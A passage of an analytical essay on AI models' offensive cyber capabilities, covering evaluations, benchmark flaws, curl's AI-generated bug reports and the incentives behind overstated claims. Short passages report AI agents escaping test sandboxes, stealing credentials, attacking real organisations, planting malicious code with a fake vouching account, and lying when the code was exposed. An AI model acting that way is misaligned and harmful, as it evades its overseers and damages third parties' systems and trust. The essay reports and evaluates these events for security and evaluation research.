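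GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks. Forescout counted the refusals as failures, but a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the ability. The same model had scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench when OpenAI tested it.

Forescout then gave the models real software, an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. The company had already found flaws in it by hand and removed several of the easier ones. Each model had five tries at finding a flaw that would let an attacker run commands.

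Only five of the 40 runs succeeded, and three of those used Claude Opus 4.6. In 28 runs the model reported a flaw that did not exist or that nobody could exploit, and in the other seven it reported none that met the standard. Yet one Opus run found a serious flaw that affected every version of OpenNDS and that Forescout's own analysts had missed.

Forescout concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, could now find and exploit vulnerabilities for inexperienced attackers. The evidence supports this better for Opus. Kimi solved all four exercises but gave a false alarm in all five of its runs on OpenNDS. Opus produced three good reports and two bad ones, but someone without the skill to check them could not have told which were good.

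Forescout searched the latest version with a framework that combined several agents with conventional code scanners. The framework produced 72 alerts and discarded 66 itself. Another agent ruled out four more by testing them on a running copy. The remaining two were real and new, and a conventional scanner had flagged both first. Forescout reported four new vulnerabilities in all, the fourth found by a customised version of the process. For the two scanner findings, the agents mostly threw out false alarms, which is a large part of an analyst's job.

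### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Writing an exploit is only one part of a break-in. AISI tests longer sequences on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which specialists have arranged vulnerabilities into a chain of attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts in April 2026.

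With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A month later, a newer version of the model finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The difference could be due to improvement or chance. The newer version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

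These results are stronger evidence of autonomy than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because AISI ran the tests itself and no expert had to approve each stage. They also go well beyond anything the critics of 2024 were assessing. But AISI pointed out that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. The attacks also begin with the intruder already having access to the network.

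### Daniel Stenberg and the reports to curl

Some practitioners changed their view as the systems improved. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *ignore the slop*, he described how his posts had shifted from complaints about stupid language models to the problem of too many good reports.

His complaints had been about "slop", meaning long, confident reports of vulnerabilities that a chatbot had invented. Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) explains that a model could write such a report in seconds, while a developer needed far longer to find out that it was worthless. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

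Even then, Stenberg still saw some use for AI in finding flaws. The previous August, Google's Big Sleep had sent curl the first accurate vulnerability report that seemed to rely on AI. A month later, researcher Joshua Rogers, working mostly with ZeroPath's tool, began sending lists of suspected bugs that conventional analysers had missed. Stenberg and his colleagues made about 50 fixes from the first list alone. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a conference talk Stenberg gave on the day the bounty ended, in which he discussed both the bad reports and the useful tools.

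The reports improved in March. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all showed signs of AI, and that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore". Between 15 and 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common. Many others described ordinary bugs. He later wrote that reports now often came with a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce.

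Ending the payments may also have driven away people who sent junk hoping for a reward. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, had dealt with about 20 security reports in ten years and then received more than 40 in one month. He found something worth looking at in about 75 percent of them.

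Stenberg's earlier complaints are consistent with his later view, because the invented reports of 2025 were bad and most of the 2026 reports were not. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the project had confirmed 81. The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July to recover from the work.

Heelan wrote that the QuickJS experiment had also changed his expectations about which hacking tasks AI would automate, and when. He now advised planning for a time when a group's capacity to write exploits depends on how much computing power it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs.

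### Those who remained sceptical

Stenberg remained sceptical of Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was dangerously good at finding flaws, which was the company's reason for restricting access to the model in April 2026. In May, he received the results of a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

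He gave two reasons. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and Mythos did not seem much better than those tools. He had also never seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of known kinds. The first reason is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledged, the earlier tools had already found the easier bugs. He also noted that he could judge the model only by what it had found in one program.

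Later events confirm that one scan could not establish a limit. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which came from the security company Aisle. The Mythos scan had therefore not reported most of the 18. It is unclear whether a longer search with the same model would have found them.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports proposed a change that would have introduced the weakness it described. Almost all the reports identified something real, but the scanner classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the project might leave the programme if the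 findings remained so minor.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that other sceptics in 2026 pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but not the benchmark results. A model can be capable of writing exploits even if criminals are slow to use it or its maker blocks such requests.

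The security researcher Thomas Ptacek played down the importance of the newest models for nearly the opposite reason. According to Willison (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek had forecast in April 2026 that within months much serious vulnerability research would consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days". In July he said he believed that an openly available model from 2025, with a suitable framework, could already break into most networks, but he offered no test of this. If he is right, some apparent limits of the 2025 models were limits of the software around them, which is another reason not to conclude from one failed set-up that a model cannot do a task.

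### Did defenders gain more?

The fixes to curl support one part of Rohlf's forecast, that AI would help defenders improve their code. They don't show that defenders gained more than attackers, since anyone can run the same tools. Stenberg expected attackers to benefit until projects had fixed their flaws and users had installed the fixes.

Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw how short that period could be. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, someone was probing his website for the flaw. In an account quoted by Willison, Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public code. He also showed that his own agents could find a bug from just a hint, although that does not prove that whoever probed his site used AI. Nobody has measured the gains on both sides by the same standard, so Rohlf's claim of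 "orders of magnitude" remains untested.

### Networks with people defending them

Heelan explained why his results reveal little about work inside a live network. An agent can try thousands of versions of an exploit on its own computer and use only the one that works. Someone moving through a victim's network has to experiment on the real machines, and a single wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. He suggested watching a legitimate job with the same difficulty, the administration of large computer systems, where one mistake might delete a company's database. Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated that job, and took this as a hint that agents could not yet reliably do the equivalent hacking.

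Within months, agents had broken into real networks by accident. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment through a zero-day vulnerability, broke out of a container at Hugging Face, stole credentials and copied data out. Hugging Face thought a person could have used the same exploits, but not as quickly. The intrusion is direct evidence that an agent can get through a working company's defences. However, the agent used an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, and Hugging Face runs strangers' code as part of its business, so it gives intruders more ways in than most companies do.

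Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. The attacks affected three organisations, and the agents got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. These break-ins show that some real networks are easier to break into than AISI's simulated ones, but no one could use them to estimate how often an agent would succeed against a well-defended network.

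AISI also had an accident that same month, and this time people noticed. During a test with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. It created a second account to vouch for the change and sent the maintainers deceptive emails. Someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, and the attack failed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* had reported in May that AISI was building harder tests with active defences.

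## What expertise was missing, and on which side

Rohlf ended his February 2024 critique by explaining why so many people had accepted the website paper. He saw "a gap between AI experts and cyber security experts", and thought security would not get the full value of language models until that gap closed. He assumed the researchers had acted in good faith. He attributed the excitement to AI specialists who knew too little about the history of hacking and the tools already in use.

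### Which knowledge would have caught which error

For each of the main errors, one piece of security knowledge would have been enough.

| Error | Knowledge that would have caught it | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with sqlmap or Burp | The standard tools of a penetration tester | Both tools are public |
| No check on whether GPT-4 could download its exploits | How to look up the public exploits for a CVE | The CVE entry and a web search |
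| Reading first place on HackerOne as proof of the greatest skill | What the ranking rewards | HackerOne's published rules |
| No indicators of compromise for GTG-1002 | What incident responders publish | Most threat reports |
| "80 percent of ransomware attacks use AI" | Which groups are active and how they break in | Incident response data |

Little of this expertise takes years to learn. Rohlf compiled his list of exploits from the CVE identifiers in the April 2024 paper, and the researchers could have done the same before publishing. On ransomware, *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who said any serious incident response company would name the same "classics" as the ways attackers get in, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices at the edge of a network.

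Rohlf's diagnosis fits the university researchers better than the companies. XBOW had a head of security and published the outcomes of its own reports, so it knew what its rank was based on. Anthropic's threat intelligence team had indicators and shared them privately. In both cases, it was mostly reporters and readers who lacked the knowledge.

### Project Naptime and a test that was too hard

A lack of expertise can also make a model look weaker than it is. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) introduced a set of security tests from Meta, some of which measured whether language models could exploit programs of about 100 lines. A generator wrote most of these programs at random, so that no model could have memorised them, and produced a working solution for each to prove that it was solvable.

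One group of tests used buffer overflows, in which a program copies text into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the text's length. The model had to write text long enough to overrun the space and change a neighbouring number. It scored 0.5 for changing the number and 1 for setting it within a given range. In another group, which covered a wider variety of memory errors, the model had to make the program crash.

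Bhatt and colleagues reported that none of the models did "very well" and that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence "in their present states". They also noticed that models with better general coding ability did better at exploitation, and suggested that both abilities might improve together. They thanked Meta's Offensive Security Group for its help, so they had security specialists to consult.

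Glazunov and Brand (2024), vulnerability researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model received a program's entire source code and had to reply with only the attacking input. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked, and few human experts would work that way.

Since mid-2023, the Project Zero team had been building its own system, Project Naptime, which later developed into Big Sleep. The name was a joke about the naps its makers might take while it worked. Glazunov and Brand set out five principles for testing models on this kind of task:

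1. Give the model space to reason at length before it answers.
2. Let it interact with the program, so that it can learn from failed attempts.
3. Give it the specialised tools a human researcher would use.
4. Check every solution automatically and with certainty, for example by seeing whether the program crashes.
5. Run many independent attempts, because models were inefficient at pursuing several ideas within one.

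Naptime gave the model four tools and up to 16 steps per attempt. A code browser showed where the program defined and used each function. A Python tool ran scripts, which helped with exact calculations and complicated inputs. A debugger showed how the program behaved on different inputs, and a reporter let the model submit a solution for checking or give up.

The table gives the scores of GPT-4 Turbo, the best performer overall. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, which reliably detects memory errors, to Meta's test, and all the memory corruption scores use it.

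| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand announced an improvement of "up to 20x" over Meta's paper, from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows. Part of that gain came from allowing 20 attempts, whereas Meta had averaged the scores of its attempts. With one attempt, the score was 0.71, about 14 times Meta's. Most of the improvement came from letting the model reason, calculate and test an input.

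Adding AddressSanitizer alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on memory corruption from 0.16 to 0.32, because the original test had missed some of the model's successes. Naptime's tools then added only 0.04. Repeated attempts helped much more with these tools than without them, probably because the tools let the model explore different ideas instead of making similar guesses.

The announced improvement on this test, from 0.24 to 0.76, needs two corrections. Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo was 0.16, so the 0.24 may have belonged to a model that Google did not retest. Glazunov and Brand also found that a single unexpected character could crash some programs without triggering the planted flaw. When they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55. They published both sets of results, so readers could see that the test had been too lenient in one respect and too strict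 in others.

The prompt mattered as much as the tools for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the smaller models. In its instructions for the buffer overflow test, Meta did not tell models that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence that said so raised Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

More tools did not always help. With the shortcut removed, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.27 on a single attempt with Meta's prompt and 0.22 with Naptime. Using several tools gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and Glazunov and Brand thought a model needed a certain level of ability to benefit from them.

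The researchers did not conclude that AI was ready to replace them. Each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of a researcher's job is finding the right place to look. They thought models needed "substantial progress" before affecting security researchers' daily work. But GPT-4 Turbo's scores had changed greatly within two months, without any change to the model.

### What the sceptics lacked

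Half a year later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar gap on a set of capture-the-flag challenges written for high school students. Google DeepMind had reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 29 percent of them. Turtayev and colleagues, at the AI risk research group Palisade Research, reached 95 percent with simple changes. They gave the agent more tools and a fuller record of its earlier steps, had it write down a thought before each action, and allowed five attempts of up to 30 turns each.

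The two percentages involve different models and slightly different sets of tasks, so a comparison within the Palisade study is more informative. With the basic agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 30 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 50 percent in ten. With the improved agent, it solved 92 percent in five attempts. Some of that success may come from memorized answers, because an agent once submitted the answer to a different task. Turtayev and colleagues investigated and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the tasks in training.

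The design of the agent mattered on real vulnerabilities too. Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent built for capture-the-flag challenges succeeded on 2.5 percent of CVE-Bench tasks in five attempts, even when given the CVE descriptions. The best agent they tested had a success rate at least five times as high.

Some practitioners made the same mistakes as Meta and DeepMind. Rohlf gave GPT-4 a CVE description but no tools, then drew a conclusion from its failure to write an exploit. Dan Tentler asked why attackers got so much more from Claude than other users did, but overlooked how much a framework around a model can add.

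Rohlf also treated low success rates as a sign of weakness. That is reasonable for a human tester, whose time is expensive, but less so for a program that can try again for a few dollars. Retrying helps most when software can check whether an attempt worked. An attacker who gets 19 failed exploits and one that opens a shell can keep the one that works, but someone who gets about 50 false bug reports for each true one, the ratio Heelan estimated in his ksmbd experiment, has to read through them to find the true one.

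Both sides found the speed of improvement the hardest thing to judge. Experience with GPT-4 was a poor guide to what agents could do two years later, whereas a practitioner's experience of a tool normally stays useful for years. For example, sqlmap does much the same job today as it did a decade ago. Even AISI, whose work includes measuring the speed of AI progress, had to revise its estimate within three months.

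This part of the missing expertise did not split neatly between AI specialists and security specialists. Two of the clearest underestimates came from Meta and Google DeepMind, both leading AI developers, and vulnerability researchers corrected Meta's. Rohlf also saw part of the problem, since he expected better browser software to help the April 2024 agent. Glazunov and Brand succeeded because they knew how a human researcher works and had spent a year learning what models do badly.

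### How mixed teams formed

Some critics and evaluators were soon working together. Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the next edition of its tests, in August 2024, four months after Rohlf's second critique. The paper thanks him for feedback and guidance "through all phases of this work". By 2025 and 2026, security specialists had regular roles in testing AI, though these differed between institutions.

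The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists to design and run its tests. Its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, invites security experts and software engineers to join its cyber team. Their work includes building simulated networks, testing models before release and checking whether a model has cheated. The team also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency.

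In another advert, the AI Security Institute required proven experience in at least one area of "red-teaming", or attacking systems to test them. A similar advert, *Cybersecurity Researcher*, listed penetration testing, bug bounties and vulnerability research among the accepted backgrounds. The successful candidate would improve the automatic grading and add monitoring and simulated users to the test networks. These duties address two weaknesses of earlier tests: unreliable graders and unmonitored networks.

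AI developers have mostly brought in outside companies. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers developers and governments large practice networks designed by people who carry out the same attacks for clients. The company argues that ordinary capture-the-flag challenges are too short to reveal where models struggle, but it is advertising a product that depends on that argument.

Anthropic uses outside specialists to check results rather than to design tests. It hired six security research firms to review flaws that its models reported in open-source software. According to Anthropic (2026), the firms reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. XBOW's own staff did similar checks before sending reports to HackerOne, but Anthropic's reviewers work for other companies, and Anthropic publishes how often their assessments differ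 from the model's.

### Reviews that changed a published result

Anthropic's figures show the effect of such a review. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had examined 1,752 of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6 percent of those examined were real flaws, but only 62.4 percent deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic therefore expected the 6,202 findings to yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, more than a third fewer than the model had reported.

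The larger review was also much less favorable than an earlier one. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it based its claim of thousands of serious flaws on 198 reports. Its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in about 90 percent of those reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. The two reviews' percentages measure slightly different things, but the drop suggests that the first sample was not typical.

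Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that 21,119 of 23,019 findings still had no outside review in May. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings from all of Anthropic's models and judged 94.2 percent of those reviewed to be real. That rate includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches, then 629, a more reliable measure of impact.

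In a second example, the Illinois laboratory corrected CVE-Bench's grading while developing a checklist for tests of AI agents with researchers from several institutions, including four from AISI. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the checklist, which has two main criteria. The first is that an agent can pass only if it has the ability being tested, and the second is that the grader recognises success correctly. Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven had problems with the first and seven with the second.

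The two main faults in CVE-Bench took different skills to find. One was treating the word SLEEP in a log as proof that the database had paused, which anyone who understands time-based SQL injection would know is wrong. The other showed up in trial runs, where agents passed the test for one kind of attack suspiciously often. An experienced tester of AI systems would notice that without knowing much about hacking.

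The researchers wrote that the checklist had reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points and that cybersecurity experts had confirmed this. The correction was real, but the 33-point figure is doubtful. It seems to be based on the drop in scores on the SQL injection tasks, which were too few to lower the overall score that much.

The strongest case of outside criticism changing a result is the ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew about six months after the paper's date. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported that a revised version was in preparation. Before the withdrawal, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, had told readers of a security news site that the 80.83 percent figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

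### Ignorance or incentives

The ransomware paper also fits poorly with the theory that overstated claims come from a lack of security knowledge. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) had two co-authors from Safe Security, the company's chief information security officer and a threat researcher. Both jobs require the knowledge needed to catch the mistake. Beaumont pointed instead to commercial ties. He said that Safe Security sold an AI product the paper helped to promote, and that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on the company's advisory board without disclosing it in the paper.

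Incentives also explain why many of the overstatements appear in headline claims rather than in the detailed accounts. If XBOW and Anthropic had simply been ignorant, both should have contained the same errors. XBOW claimed that its tool needed "no human input" and then described what people had done. Anthropic described an attack "largely executed without human intervention" and then listed the points where people had stepped in. The *Project Glasswing* update opens with more than ten thousand serious flaws found by Anthropic and its partners. The outside reviewers' lower success rate for severity appears further down and applies only to open-source software.

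Press coverage then left out the few qualifications there were. Fang and colleagues defined "zero-day" in their June 2024 paper, but most headlines did not. A reporter with a few hours to cover a result is unlikely to read HackerOne's scoring rules, and a modest claim attracts fewer readers.

Incentives could explain both exaggerated and understated results, however, which makes the explanation hard to prove wrong. Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* alongside Llama 3, a model it was releasing openly and would not have wanted people to consider dangerous, so incentives could explain the low scores it reported. But inexperience with agents explains them just as well, and Meta also published the test's code, which allowed Google to find the problem.

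Responses to criticism are more revealing, because someone who made an honest mistake has a reason to correct it. The Illinois laboratory compared its agent with existing tools in its second paper, although it chose unsuitable ones. It later selected flaws by a fixed rule, released its code and published the faults in its own grader, so missing expertise better explains its early errors. XBOW wrote in August 2025 that its rank proved its tool could match the highest level of security research. Incentives better explain that claim, because XBOW had published figures two months earlier that showed how the rank had come about. Anthropic is harder to classify because it corrected the request rate within a day and published indicators for other groups in 2026, but still has not explained how it arrived at 80 to 90 percent.

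The two causes need different remedies. Hiring a penetration tester helps a research group that does not know about sqlmap, but XBOW and Anthropic already employed such people. Their claims needed a reviewer who could publish an unwelcome result. AISI is closer to being that reviewer than a contractor is, although it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It also published an account of its failed precautions in the July test that reached a stranger's software project, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made since.
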